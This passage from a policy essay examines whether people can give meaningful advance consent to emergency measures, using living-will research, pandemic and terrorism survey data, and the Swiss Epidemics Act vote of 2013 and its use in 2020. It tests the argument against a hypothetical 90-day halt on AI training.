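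Slevin's patients and healthy people were different individuals, so his figures don't show anyone changing her mind. Not all patients choose as his did, either. *Preferences for chemotherapy in patients with advanced non-small cell lung cancer* (1998) reports interviews with 81 people who had already had chemotherapy. Only 22% would choose it for three extra months of life, although 68% would if it substantially relieved their symptoms without prolonging life. The studies covered different cancers and asked different questions, but together they suggest that a healthy person, a patient and someone who has already had the treatment may each give a different answer.

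### What happened to living wills

A living will records which treatments a person would want if she became too ill to decide. It is probably the closest thing in medicine to advance consent, and Fagerlin and Schneider argue that it has failed as public policy. They found problems at every step a living will depends on. People must write one, know what they will want and state it clearly. The document must then reach the people making the decision, who must understand and follow it.

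Only about 18% of Americans had a living will. In one study, all the dialysis patients thought living wills were a good idea, but only 35% had one. When Schneider asked people what was in theirs, they usually answered that they didn't want to be "a vegetable".

Even people who answer detailed questions are easily swayed by wording. When researchers described the same treatment to 201 elderly people in different ways, the share who accepted it ranged from 12% to 30%, and 77% of participants changed their minds at least once. Doctors often do little to help patients decide. Recorded conversations about advance directives had a median length of 5.6 minutes, and the doctor spoke for more than two thirds of that time.

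Preferences also change with time. A review of 11 studies found that 71% of preferences about life-sustaining treatment stayed the same overall, with individual studies ranging from 57% to 89%. Fagerlin and Schneider stress that almost a third changed in as little as two years. But Jenke and King's respondents changed 23% of their answers within one sitting, so much of the 29% that changed in the review may be ordinary inconsistency rather than a response to illness.

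A study that followed people through a stay in hospital provides better evidence that circumstances matter. Their desire for life-sustaining treatment fell significantly after they were admitted, then returned almost to its original level three to six months later. Random inconsistency wouldn't produce that pattern. A later review by Catherine Auriemma and colleagues, published in 2014, found that most preferences were stable, and that seriously ill patients, who were closest to the decision, had steadier preferences than older people in better health.

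A record of someone's wishes could still be useful if it helped others work out what she would want. *Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto and colleagues, 2001) tested this with 401 outpatients aged 65 or older, each of whom had chosen someone to decide for them, usually a spouse or child. The chosen person predicted whether the patient would want each of four treatments in nine illnesses. Some did so without help. Others first read a directive the patient had completed, about either specific illnesses or general values, and half of those who read one also discussed it with the patient.

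Neither seeing nor discussing a directive made relatives' predictions significantly more accurate for any illness or treatment. Relatives were right about 70% of the time whether or not they saw one. Discussing a directive nevertheless made many of the pairs feel that the relative understood the patient better. A poll could similarly make a government more confident that it knows what the public wants without improving its knowledge.

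Emergency doctors who had never met a patient predicted her wishes better if they had read her living will. Ministers may be more like those doctors than like a longtime spouse, so even a crude record of public opinion might improve their guesses about what the public would want.

Fagerlin and Schneider recommend that patients name someone to decide for them instead. That person will know more when the time comes than the patient could have known in advance. Many patients seem to want this. In two large studies, 71% and 78% preferred to leave the final decision about resuscitation to their family and doctor. This supports delegation, although patients choose someone they trust, and many voters don't trust their representatives.

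Fagerlin and Schneider would still recommend living wills to some patients, such as those with a clear diagnosis, an imminent crisis and strong, specific wishes. A town that floods every few years might meet similar conditions when it votes on evacuation orders, but a country voting on how to respond to a new kind of AI system would not.

### Who should win when the two selves disagree

If people's preferences change in an emergency, someone must decide which to follow. The classic argument for following the earlier ones comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he told his crew to plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast. If he begged them to release him, they were to tie him tighter.

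People make similar arrangements in ordinary life. The economist Thomas Schelling described women who asked their obstetricians not to give them anaesthesia during delivery. Some refused to have a mask of laughing gas within reach because they knew they would use it. In what psychiatrists call a "Ulysses contract", a patient, often someone with bipolar disorder, asks them to treat her during a future episode even if she objects at the time.

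The case for honouring such a contract is strong when the patient has had several episodes. She knows that mania makes her spend her savings and refuse medicine, and that she regrets it afterwards. If her doctors obeyed her during the episode, they would be putting what she wants during a few weeks of illness above what she wants the rest of the time. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin went further, arguing in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that doctors should respect a competent person's decision about her future care even if she later develops dementia and seems content.

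The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that a patient with dementia has interests of her own, and that an earlier self who never experienced her life shouldn't be able to sacrifice them. A similar objection applies to people who are still competent. A woman in labour knows something about the pain that she didn't know a month earlier. If she asks for anaesthesia, a doctor who refuses because she declined it in advance treats her as less of an authority on her own body than she was before labour began.

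When a person's choice in an emergency differs from the one she made in advance, the reason for the change matters more than whether she was calm or afraid. Calm people can neglect a danger, and frightened people can overreact to it. If she has learned a relevant fact, such as that a virus spares children, there is little reason to hold her to a plan that assumed the opposite. If she has learned nothing new but fear has made her overlook something she used to think important, such as the right to a trial, her earlier choice has a stronger claim to be followed.

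People often change their minds both because they have learned something and because they are panicking. A public that turns against the 90-day halt after a week may have learned how much it costs, and may also be panicking about share prices. A short delay could help to separate the two. The law might let the legislature end the halt early, but only if it votes to do so twice, a week apart. By the second vote, some of the panic might have passed, but people would still know what they had learned.

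Ulysses also had advantages that few governments have. He knew what the song would do to him, and that he would be safe once the ship had passed the island. A voter who approves the 90-day law knows how long the halt will last, but not how dangerous the system will be or whether the danger will be over when the halt ends.

### Who ties whom

The political theorist Jon Elster made the comparison with Ulysses famous in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). At first he thought it applied to constitutions too, because a nation could bind itself while calm against what it might later do in a passion. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he largely withdrew the comparison, having come to think that people who write constitutions mostly bind others, such as political opponents and later generations, and may do so for their own advantage.

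Elster's correction applies well to emergency laws. The legislators who pass the 90-day law don't train AI systems, so they are binding the companies rather than themselves. If the law only permits a halt, it doesn't bind the government either. A law that required a halt unless the legislature voted against it would be closer to what Ulysses did, because it would restrain ministers who were tempted to let a profitable company continue.

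A referendum doesn't avoid the problem, since the 60% who vote for the law also bind the 40% who vote against it. A Ulysses contract, by contrast, restrains only the patient who signs it.

The people who approve a measure in advance may not be the ones who have to live with it. Suppose 60% of every city's residents approve in advance of a curfew in any city that terrorists attack. Terrorists then attack a city with 5% of the country's population, and after a week indoors only 30% of its residents still support the curfew. If nobody elsewhere has changed their mind, national support falls only to 58.5%. A minister could truthfully say that public support has barely changed, although most of the people under curfew want it to end.

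A patient is in one state at a time, but in an emergency some members of the public will be terrified, some bored and some barely aware of what has happened. The public therefore has no single frightened state for its earlier, calm decision to overrule. There is also no unaffected group to enforce the measure, because the ministers, judges and police officers responsible belong to the same society. They may be just as frightened as everyone else, or may have their own reasons for keeping the measure in force.

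The more time passes between a law's approval and the emergency it was written for, the fewer of the people subject to it will ever have agreed to it. Suppose 60% of voters approve a law, and each year 2% of the electorate dies or leaves and is replaced by new voters. Even if none of the original supporters changes their mind, they will make up only half the electorate after about nine years and 44% after fifteen. The new voters may well support the law, but the government would have to ask them to find out.

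## Survey answers before a crisis compared with behaviour during it

In late 2004, researchers from Harvard and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked people in the United States, Hong Kong, Singapore and Taiwan about quarantining anyone exposed to a serious contagious disease. The resulting paper, *Attitudes toward the use of quarantine in a public health emergency* (Blendon et al., 2006), is a rare record of what Americans thought about such measures long before COVID-19.

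According to Bioethics Today's *Yes We Love Quarantine. Please Don't Do It*, 76% of Americans favoured quarantine, but only 42% did when told that people who refused could be arrested. Among Black Americans, support fell from 90% to 33%, and among white Americans from 76% to 46%. In Hong Kong, Singapore and Taiwan, which had all used quarantine against SARS in 2003, majorities supported it even with the threat of arrest. Experience seems to have mattered for masks too. *Americans for quarantine not forced compliance* (2006) reports that 53% of Americans would support requiring everyone to wear a mask, compared with 96% of people in Taiwan, where about nine in ten had recently worn one in public.

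*Public Attitudes, Behaviors, and Beliefs Related to COVID-19* (Czeisler, Tynan and colleagues, 2020) found that 79.5% of 1,676 American adults surveyed in May 2020 supported stay-at-home orders and the closure of non-essential businesses. That is close to the 76% of 2004, although a stay-at-home order confines healthy people as well as those exposed to the disease. The difference between groups was also similar, with 89% of Black respondents and 78% of white respondents in favour, though only about 84 Black people took part.

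The events of 2020 didn't really test the 42%, though it may look like a bad forecast. Czeisler and colleagues' question did not mention arrest, and American states mostly relied on people to stay at home without the police making them.

### Giving up liberties

Americans become more willing to give up liberties after an attack, then less willing as it recedes. In April 1995, soon after a bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City, 53% of those with an opinion thought the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. By 1997 only 32% did. Pew Research Center's *Eight Years After 9/11, Fewer See Need to Sacrifice Liberties for Safety* (2009) reports a share of 55% a few weeks after September 11, 2001, or about 61% of those with an opinion. The share of all respondents fell to 40% in 2007 and 27% in 2009, although Pew found 40% again in 2011. Someone using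 the 1997 poll to predict opinion after a major attack would have guessed about half the share found after September 11.

People can think that some sacrifice will be necessary without accepting a particular one. In *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, Davis and Silver (2004) analysed a national survey taken soon after the September 11 attacks. The more threatened people felt, the less they supported civil liberties. But at any level of threat, people who distrusted the government were less willing to trade liberty for security.

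Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002) reports that 1,488 people interviewed between November 2001 and January 2002 supported some security powers and opposed others. A national identity card had 54% support, and 71% favoured making it a crime to belong to a terrorist organisation. But 66% opposed government monitoring of phone calls and e-mails, and 77% opposed searching suspected terrorists without a warrant. Congress had already expanded the government's surveillance powers in the Patriot Act in October 2001. A National Academies report describes public tolerance of antiterrorism surveillance in those months as extremely high, but notes that people still worried about their liberties.

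*Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) tracked a similar trade-off week by week during COVID-19, using about 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries. Early in the pandemic, 77% of respondents were willing to sacrifice their own rights during a crisis to protect the health of society, ranging from 42% in Japan to 83% in China. Many American and European commentators had misjudged this willingness. According to the paper, the media often described a full lockdown as politically impossible in a liberal democracy.

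The question presented the sacrifice together with its benefit, which probably helped. Still, in a separate test, the answers correlated with behaviour, including whether people donated the researchers' money to civil liberties groups and whether they backed petitions against lockdowns.

Alsan and colleagues also ran an experiment in which half the participants learned how quickly the virus could spread and overwhelm hospitals. They estimated from the results that raising worry about health by one standard deviation made people 16 percentage points more likely to say they would sacrifice their own rights. In an earlier version of the paper, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) found that as worry declined between March and mid-June 2020, willingness fell by about a third of a standard deviation. Willingness then levelled off until mid-October, when it began to rise slowly. The relationship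 between worry and willingness stayed nearly constant throughout.

They suggest a simple model in which each person gives up a liberty once the danger she perceives crosses her own threshold. Suppose people's thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 10. If everyone rates the danger at 4 in a quiet year, 8 in the first month of a pandemic and 6 by the summer, support for a restriction will go from 40% to 80% to 60% without anyone changing her threshold. The 40% would be a poor forecast of support in the first month, even though people had settled views when they were surveyed. A better survey would ask how bad things would have to get before they accepted the restriction.

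### What people said they would do

Following a rule is usually harder than approving of it. In autumn 2006, Blendon, Koonin and colleagues surveyed 1,697 Americans for *Public Response to Community Mitigation Measures for Pandemic Influenza* (2008). They described a severe outbreak and asked respondents whether they would follow various kinds of official advice. Only 41% of respondents said they knew what "pandemic flu" meant. In later surveys, during real outbreaks, people reported what they had done.

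| Action | Americans who said in 2006 that they would | People who reported doing it in an outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the whole household at home if one member is ill | 85% | 84.5% of households asked to stay home, Melbourne, 2009 |
| Stay at home when ill | 94% | 42.5% of people with symptoms, UK, late 2020 to January 2021 |
| Avoid shops, events, services and parties | 79–92% | 11–36% of caregivers, Michigan, 2009 |
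| Reduce contact with people outside the household | 88% | 77% "in self-isolation", US, May 2020 |

The Melbourne figure comes from *Recommendations for and compliance with social restrictions during implementation of school closures*, a survey of 314 households affected by closures early in the 2009 swine flu pandemic. It matches the American promises almost exactly, but the conditions favoured compliance. The virus was new and alarming, and most families only had to stay home for about a week. Families that broke quarantine may also have been less likely to return the survey.

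The Michigan figures, from *Knowledge, Attitudes, and Practices of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions following School Dismissals*, look much worse, but they aren't good evidence that people broke their promises. The Americans questioned in 2006 had imagined a severe outbreak in which officials told them to avoid these places for a month. Swine flu was milder, so most people in Michigan never faced that situation.

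British behaviour during COVID-19 is a fairer test because the disease was severe and the government told people with symptoms to stay at home. In *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK*, Smith, Potts and colleagues (2021) used a strict standard that counted anyone who left home for any reason in the first ten days as having failed to isolate. *Intention to adhere to test, trace, and isolate during the COVID‐19 pandemic* points out that many breaches carried little risk, such as exercising outdoors away from other people. About half of Smith and colleagues' participants could not identify the main symptoms, so some people may have gone out without realising that the rule applied to them. But these factors are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 94% and 42.5%.

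People can also describe their own behaviour too favourably. In Czeisler and colleagues' survey, 77.3% of respondents said they were in self-isolation, but 91.5% said they had been to a public area in the previous week, so at least 68.8% said both. Most had probably gone out for food and didn't think it counted. *Early public adherence with and support for stay-at-home COVID-19 mitigation strategies*, a survey of Americans and Australians a month earlier, also relied on people's own reports, and 81.8% said they were following the policies.

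Parents overestimated how well they could control their children. In the 2006 survey, 85% thought they could keep their children away from public transport, events and gatherings outside the home during a three-month school closure. When an outbreak closed schools in North Carolina, parents accepted the closure, but children still went to other public places (Johnson, Moore and colleagues, 2008, *Household Responses to School Closure Resulting from Outbreak of Influenza B*). Students also had significant contact with the community during a closure that lasted only a week (Miller, Danon and colleagues, 2010, *Student Behavior during a School Closure Caused by Pandemic Influenza A/H1N1*).

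People were better at predicting what would stop them from staying at home. In 2006, a quarter of employed respondents said that missing 7 to 10 days of work would cause serious financial problems, and 57% said a month would. Only 57% said they would stay at home if officials advised it but their employer told them to come in. In Britain, people in financial hardship and people working in key sectors were less likely to follow the rules. In the American survey of May 2020, 63% of essential workers said they were isolating, compared with 81% of other workers. A planner in 2006 could have learned more from the answers about wages and employers than from the 94% who said they would stay at home.

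### Intending to get a vaccine

Surveys before the two pandemic vaccination campaigns mispredicted uptake in opposite directions. In September 2009, a Harvard poll found that 40% of American adults were "absolutely certain" they would get the swine flu vaccine. The CDC later estimated that fewer than a quarter of adults had got it. Some had tried but couldn't get a dose because supplies were short that autumn. By the time there was plenty of vaccine, the worst of the outbreak had passed and getting vaccinated seemed less worthwhile.

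In September 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine had finished its trials, 50% of Americans told Gallup they would take an approved one if it were available immediately. A year later, about three quarters of adults had received at least one dose. By then, people had learned that the vaccines worked well and had seen friends and relatives take them without harm. Some employers had also begun to require vaccination, so some people may have been vaccinated without wanting to be.

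More ordinary health decisions usually follow the swine flu pattern. In *Intention–Behavior Relations* (2002), the psychologist Paschal Sheeran reviewed research on behaviour such as exercise and cancer screening. Typically, 47% of people who intended to act failed to do so, while only 7% of those who did not intend to act did so anyway. If those rates applied to the 94% of Americans who said they would stay at home when ill, about 50% of the public would have stayed at home. This is much closer to the British figure than 94% is, although the match is partly luck because the situations are so different.

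Thomas Webb and Sheeran combined 47 experiments in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006). Interventions that strengthened people's intentions by an average of 0.66 standard deviations changed their behaviour by only 0.36. A campaign that gets more people to promise to obey a future curfew may therefore have a smaller effect on how many obey it.

### Officials' predictions about the public

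Governments can also be wrong about what people will do, especially if they expect panic. Disaster researchers define panic as fleeing or grabbing what you need without regard for others. The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli began studying such behaviour in the 1950s and found it rare. After the 2005 London bombings, John Drury and colleagues collected accounts from survivors, many of whom had been trapped underground in the dark. In *The Nature of Collective Resilience* (2009), they reported far more examples of strangers helping each other than of people behaving selfishly. Survivors may prefer to remember kindness, but studies of other disasters have reached similar conclusions.

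Fear of panic can itself cause harm. During Hurricane Katrina, the mayor of New Orleans moved police from search and rescue to stopping looters, amid media reports of violence that later proved false or exaggerated. An official who expects the public to panic may also hide a danger or seek more force than she needs. She would then be asking people to consent in advance to measures against a panic that is unlikely to happen.

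In March 2020, British officials worried that people would tire of restrictions. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, warned that if restrictions began too early, this would happen just when they mattered most. More than 600 behavioural scientists signed an open letter asking the government for evidence of this "behavioural fatigue". The national lockdown began on 23 March. *Flagging vs rising adherence* says that some governments that were slow to act, including Britain's, had cited doubts about whether citizens would follow the rules.

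Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues (2021), in *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours*, examined 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries and mobile-phone data from 124. They adjusted for the strictness of government policy, so that people wouldn't seem less compliant just because the rules had relaxed. Five to six months after restrictions began, people's ratings of how much they avoided gatherings had fallen by 0.68 points on a five-point scale, before recovering slightly to 0.54 points below the starting level. Phone data also showed people going out more at first, then somewhat less. Adherence declined less in countries where people trusted each other more.

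Mask wearing, by contrast, rose by almost a full point over about seven months. If people had simply been losing the will to cooperate, mask wearing should have fallen too. Petherick and colleagues suggest that wearing a mask takes little effort and becomes a habit, while not seeing friends gets harder over time. The researchers could not tell how much of the decline in distancing was due to weariness.

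Lilleholt, Zettler and colleagues (2023) measured pandemic fatigue directly in *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale*, defining it as growing exhaustion with recommended behaviour and a loss of motivation to follow it. According to the University of Erfurt's *New Research Findings on the Causes and Consequences of Pandemic Fatigue*, they concluded that it made people less likely to follow health advice.

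British officials were right that people might tire of restrictions, but that was a weak reason to delay them. Distancing declined over months, while infections in Britain in March 2020 were doubling every few days. The officials' prediction was also about the most demanding behaviour, and would have been badly wrong about masks.

### Why the errors run both ways

People answering a survey before a crisis don't experience the hardship of doing what they promise, so they are too optimistic about staying at home for ten days or keeping a teenager indoors. They also don't yet feel the danger, which makes them too reluctant to accept restrictions, as the hot-cold empathy gap would predict. This second error often matters more for a restriction on everyone, because a person can support a lockdown without following every rule herself. This would explain how nearly 80% of Americans could support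 stay-at-home orders when most of them were still going out.

It's also easier to accept a sacrifice when other people are making it too. Survey questions rarely describe what everyone else will be doing, so someone asked in advance about staying at home may picture herself alone indoors while life goes on outside. In April 2020, the shops were shut, her friends were at home and the parties she would have missed weren't happening.

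Foad, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *The limitations of polling data in understanding public support*, surveyed 212 people in Britain twice, six months apart. Most supported most of the COVID-19 measures but considered many of the side effects unacceptable. They also judged the threat of the disease partly by how drastic the government's response was. The sample was small, but if this is common, a lockdown creates some of its own support, so a high approval rating a week later is weaker evidence that people would have consented beforehand.

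Hypothetical questions can mislead even when the subject is familiar and nothing frightening is involved. Kaderabek and Sinibaldi (2022), in *Assessing Measurement Error in Hypothetical Questions*, studied people with doctorates who had already taken part in a long-running survey. A randomly chosen group received a new version that filled in some of their earlier answers for them to check. The rest completed the usual version and then said how they would have felt about the new one. In the first group, 72% were very comfortable with seeing their old answers, but only 50% of the second group thought they would have been. The second group was also more likely to expect annoyance, concern and confusion than the first group was to report them.

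People were randomly assigned to receive the new version, so differences between the groups can't easily explain the result. The hypothetical answers were still of some use, because both groups liked the idea overall and the researchers would have made the same decision whichever group they had asked. The 22-point error would have mattered if opinion had been more evenly divided, as it often is on emergency powers.

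### Asking better questions in advance

None of the comparisons between the American surveys of 2004 and 2006 and later outbreaks is based on the same people. The studies being compared also differ in country, disease, wording and how researchers found respondents. A match such as 85% in America and 84.5% in Melbourne could be a coincidence, and a gap could reflect a change in the population or its trust in government. To measure how often people fail to do what they said they would, researchers would have to question a large panel before an emergency and again during it.

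The surveys that came closest to predicting behaviour asked about specific consequences. Questions about lost wages identified people who would struggle to stay at home, and the question about arrest showed that many Black Americans who supported quarantine did not want the police to enforce it. *Public perceptions of quarantine*, a telephone survey taken after an outbreak, found strong support even for serious legal penalties, but only with legal safeguards and help for the people confined. A government that wants advance consent to a quarantine law could state the penalties and sick pay in its survey question.

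Experience may also improve answers. *Americans’ support for future pandemic policies* asked about another pandemic like COVID-19, and 71% said they would be likely to support two or three months of mandatory masks in shops and businesses. Unlike most Americans in 2004, respondents knew what wearing a mask was like. But about 18 of those 71 percentage points came from people only "somewhat" likely to support the rule. A new disease might also spread in a way that masks do little to prevent.

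Few people would have to obey the 90-day halt to AI training, but public opinion of it could still change greatly. Anyone can see on the news that a pandemic is filling hospitals, but an AI system could cross a dangerous threshold in a test that only a few engineers witnessed. The public's clearest sign of danger might then be the halt. If support rose from 60% to 80% in the following week, the minister who ordered the halt could easily mistake the effect of her decision for public consent.

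## The Swiss vote on epidemic powers in 2013 and their use in 2020

On 22 September 2013, 60.0% of Swiss voters approved a revised Epidemics Act, on a turnout of 46.8%. On 16 March 2020 the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, used the broadest power in the Act to close most shops, restaurants and places of entertainment. The Swiss case is probably the closest thing to a real test of advance consent, because a whole electorate formally authorised the power and then lived under it.

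### Three levels of danger

The Act replaced a law from 1970. Strasser recounts in *Warnungen vor Zwangsimpfungen schrecken die Mehrheit nicht* (2019) that the government began the revision after SARS and swine flu because it wanted to detect and fight epidemics faster. Two months before the vote, the Federal Office of Public Health (BAG) explained the new system in a factsheet, *Das neue Epidemiengesetz* (2013). The Federal Council's powers depend on which of three situations the country is in.

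| Situation | BAG's examples | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Tuberculosis, HIV, local measles outbreaks | Mainly the cantons, under federal supervision |
| Special | SARS, swine flu, a moderate flu pandemic | The Federal Council, after consulting the cantons, using a fixed list of measures |
| Extraordinary | A worst case such as the 1918 flu | The Federal Council, using whatever measures are necessary |

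Under Article 6, a special situation exists if the usual authorities can't control an outbreak that is especially likely to spread or that seriously threatens public health, the economy or other areas of life. It also exists if the World Health Organization has declared an international emergency that endangers Switzerland. The Federal Council can then impose measures on individuals or the whole population, require doctors to help, and make vaccination compulsory for certain groups.

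Article 7, on the extraordinary situation, is a single sentence that lets the Federal Council order the necessary measures for all or part of the country. It doesn't define the situation, list the measures or set a time limit. BAG said this was because nobody can define unforeseeable threats in detail. It added that the article only repeated an emergency power the Federal Council already had under the constitution, and that the 1970 law contained the same power.

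### A campaign about vaccination

Parliament passed the Act by 149 votes to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 2 in the other. Its opponents then collected 77,360 valid signatures, more than the 50,000 a referendum requires. Daniel Trappitsch, a naturopath, led the campaign with a network critical of vaccination. The youth wing of the right-wing Swiss People's Party joined because it disliked giving the federal government more power, and some Christian groups feared that lessons on preventing disease would sexualise young children.

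Opponents of the new Act mainly argued that the state would force people to be vaccinated. This was an odd reason to prefer the old law, which let cantons make vaccination compulsory for the general population, while the new Act allowed this only for specific groups and only in serious danger. People could refuse under either law, although a nurse who did so might have to move to another ward.

Some politicians on the left had doubts too. Yvonne Gilli, a doctor and Green member of parliament, saw no medical need for the new law, but was willing to give the government a greater say in "extraordinary situations only". Swissinfo's *Vote shows fear of epidemics and central power*, which quotes her, explains that such situations pose an immediate threat to the country. Gilli had therefore accepted in advance the kind of power the government would use in 2020.

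Few voters heard much of this. The campaign was quiet, and a same-day vote on abolishing conscription overshadowed it. The media gave most space to a third question, about what 24 petrol-station shops could sell between 1 and 5 in the morning. Elser (2013), in *Für Wehrpflicht, Impfzwang und Bratwürste*, argues that the campaign was slack because nearly the whole political establishment supported the Act. Nobody wanted to spend money or effort defending it, so its opponents could decide what the debate was about.

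The government sends every voter a booklet explaining the questions on the ballot. In the booklet for this vote, *Volksabstimmung vom 22. September 2013* (Bundesrat, 2013), the explanation and both sides' arguments take up eight pages, which never mention the special or the extraordinary situation by name. The Federal Council (Bundesrat) told voters that a dangerous, fast-spreading disease would call for nationwide measures, but the only example it gave was compulsory vaccination for certain groups. It added that such an emergency had never occurred.

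Voters could find Articles 6 and 7 in the full text of the Act, which fills the next 26 pages. They had to read on to Article 40 to learn that the authorities could close schools and businesses. The opponents did cite Article 7 in their part of the booklet, but as evidence that compulsory vaccination could apply to everyone. A Yes campaign leaflet, *Für einen wirksamen Schutz vor ansteckenden Krankheiten* (2013), gave four reasons to support the Act: better protection from epidemics, safer hospitals, action against antibiotic resistance and tighter limits on compulsory vaccination.

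### What voters thought they were deciding

Interviewers telephoned 1,513 eligible voters within 13 days of the vote for VOX, a survey series that has followed every national vote since 1977. Fossati, Milic and Widmer (2013) report the results in *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmung vom 22. September 2013*. Many respondents hadn't voted, so the figures for voters come from about 700 people on some questions and 940 on others. Of the voters in the sample, 59.3% had approved the Act, very close to the real result.

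Voters found it harder to decide on epidemic powers than on the other two questions on the ballot, with 38% calling the decision hard, compared with 16% for petrol-station shops and 9% for conscription. On epidemic powers, 44% made up their minds only in the last two weeks, a quarter of them in the final week.

When interviewers asked voters what the Act was about, 51% talked about compulsory vaccination. Only 10% named the Federal Council's powers in an epidemic, and 17% couldn't say what they had voted on. Among people who hadn't voted, 49% couldn't say.

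These figures somewhat overstate voters' confusion. About half of the answers about vaccination were fairly specific. For example, some voters correctly said that the federal government could now require it for certain groups. Fossati and colleagues also counted only the first thing each person mentioned, so someone who began with vaccination may have known about the other powers.

The reasons people gave for their votes suggest that more than 10% had thought about federal power. Among yes voters, 18% gave federal power as their first reason, behind protecting the population (21%) and support for vaccination or for making it compulsory (20%). Among no voters, 9% gave opposition to federal power as their first reason. At most about one voter in five mentioned the Federal Council's powers in any of their reasons. These figures don't measure how many understood that those powers included closing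 restaurants.

Many voters relied on trust instead. Among those who trusted the government, 69% voted for the Act, compared with 40% of those who didn't. About one in six yes voters said they had followed a recommendation, usually the Federal Council's. Following advice on a complicated law is reasonable, and it isn't blind deference in Cristina Lafont's sense if the government's record gives people grounds to trust it. But such voters had mainly decided whether to trust the government, and relied on its judgment of the Act.

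The best evidence that the consent was real is that more than half of the people who wrongly thought the Act would introduce compulsory vaccination voted for it anyway. Of all yes voters, 31% agreed that the state could now order forced vaccination too easily. Fossati and colleagues conclude that many citizens would accept compulsory vaccination during an acute threat.

In one respect, those voters had approved something harsher than the law they got. They might still have rejected the milder measures, because closing businesses differs from requiring vaccination in more than severity. A retired doctor might support requiring nurses to be vaccinated and still object to the government closing her son's café.

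### What the government did in 2020

The Act came into force in January 2016. On 28 February 2020 the Federal Council declared a special situation and banned events with more than 1,000 people. On 16 March it declared an extraordinary situation. Schools closed, as did most businesses serving the public in person, except food shops and pharmacies. From 21 March the government banned gatherings of more than five people in public. It urged people to stay at home but never imposed a general curfew. The extraordinary situation ended on 19 June, but the special situation continued until spring 2022.

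The power to make vaccination compulsory dominated the 2013 campaign. The conference of cantonal health directors (GDK) notes in *Herbstsession 2026* (2026) that no authority has ever used this power under the Act, and that nobody seriously considered doing so even during COVID-19. Voters had barely discussed the measure that the government did use in 2020.

Many of the people living under the closures had not given even nominal consent in 2013. Turnout was 46.8%, so the 60.0% who voted yes made up 28% of the electorate. Only 22% of eligible voters under 30 took part, compared with more than 60% of those aged 60 or over. Most Swiss citizens under 24 in March 2020 had been too young to vote on the Act, and about a quarter of the country's residents were foreign nationals, who can't vote in national referendums.

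### Approval after the fact

The Swiss later voted four times on how the government had handled the pandemic or might handle another, and sided with the government each time.

| Date | Question | Result | What the opposite result would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2021 | COVID-19 Act | 60.2% yes | Ended the Act, including financial aid, that September |
| 28 November 2021 | Changes to the Act, including the COVID certificate | 62.0% yes | Ended those changes in March 2022 |
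| 18 June 2023 | Extending parts of the Act to mid-2024 | 61.9% yes | Ended the extension that December |
| 9 June 2024 | Initiative "For freedom and physical integrity" | 73.7% no | Added a new right to the constitution |

An unusual rule made the first three votes possible. The Swiss parliament can bring an urgent law into force at once, but if opponents collect enough signatures, the law lapses after a year unless voters approve it. Voters can therefore decide after seeing how the law works in practice.

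By 2021 voters knew far more about epidemic powers than they had in 2013. Nearly all had lived through closures, and the campaigns were long and bitter. In November 2021 turnout was 65.7%, and about 41% of the electorate voted yes, compared with 28% eight years earlier.

But the power to close businesses came from the Epidemics Act, which the country hasn't voted on since 2013. The later votes were on the COVID-19 Act, which parliament passed in September 2020 mainly to deal with the consequences of the pandemic, such as by aiding companies and workers. A restaurant owner who hated the closures had a good reason to vote yes in June 2021, because a no would have ended the aid without reopening any businesses.

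The vote of November 2021 has a similar problem. Pautasso (2022), in *On COVID law backing at referendum and COVID incidence in Swiss cantons*, treats it as a decision on whether to keep the government's measures against the virus, and many voters probably saw it that way. Legally, the most contentious issue was the certificate, which showed that someone had been vaccinated, had recovered or had tested negative. Pautasso found that cantons with higher vaccination rates supported the law more, with a correlation of 0.91. A vaccinated voter could approve the certificate with little inconvenience to herself, since it mostly restricted other people.

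The 2024 initiative would have required the state to get a person's consent before interfering with their body or mind, and would have banned it from penalising them for refusing. Its supporters launched it in the autumn of 2020 with vaccination in mind. But the Federal Council's *Initiative ‘For freedom and physical integrity’* explains that the text didn't mention vaccination and could have affected police work and criminal punishment. Someone who opposed compulsory vaccination could sensibly have voted against the initiative because of these wider effects.

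Even a clear vote in favour of the closures couldn't have supplied the consent that was missing in 2013. A patient may be glad that a surgeon operated on her while she was unconscious, but that doesn't mean she had agreed to it. The closures may also have persuaded some Swiss voters that closures were necessary, since the British survey described in the previous section suggested that people judge a threat partly by how drastic the government's response is.

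Approval afterwards can also hold a government to account. A defeat in June 2021 would have embarrassed the Federal Council and ended part of its programme. It can also provide better advance consent for the next emergency, because people who have lived through one know much more about what they are agreeing to. The later Swiss votes provided some of this consent, but a vote on Article 7 itself would have provided more.

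### The same cantons, eight years apart

National support was 60.0% for the Epidemics Act in 2013 and 62.0% in the November 2021 vote, but support changed much more in some cantons. It fell in all six cantons with a French-speaking majority, including Geneva, where it went from 77.8% to 62.9%. It rose in 17 of the 18 other cantons compared, most of all in Schaffhausen, from 50.0% to 59.9%, and fell by 0.2 percentage points in Obwalden. This comparison combines Fossati and colleagues' provisional results with Pautasso's figures and leaves out the two Appenzell half-cantons because Pautasso reports their results inconsistently.

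Across the 24 cantons, the correlation between the two votes is 0.69. Among the 18 without a French-speaking majority it is 0.91, so those most sceptical of the Epidemics Act were nearly always the most sceptical of the COVID-19 changes. Schwyz rejected both, with 45.5% in favour of the Act and 48.6% in favour of the changes.

This gives some support to the view that the public has real opinions about future events. If voters in 2013 had answered more or less at random, the cantons would have had similar results, and any small differences wouldn't have reappeared eight years later, so the votes reflected something lasting.

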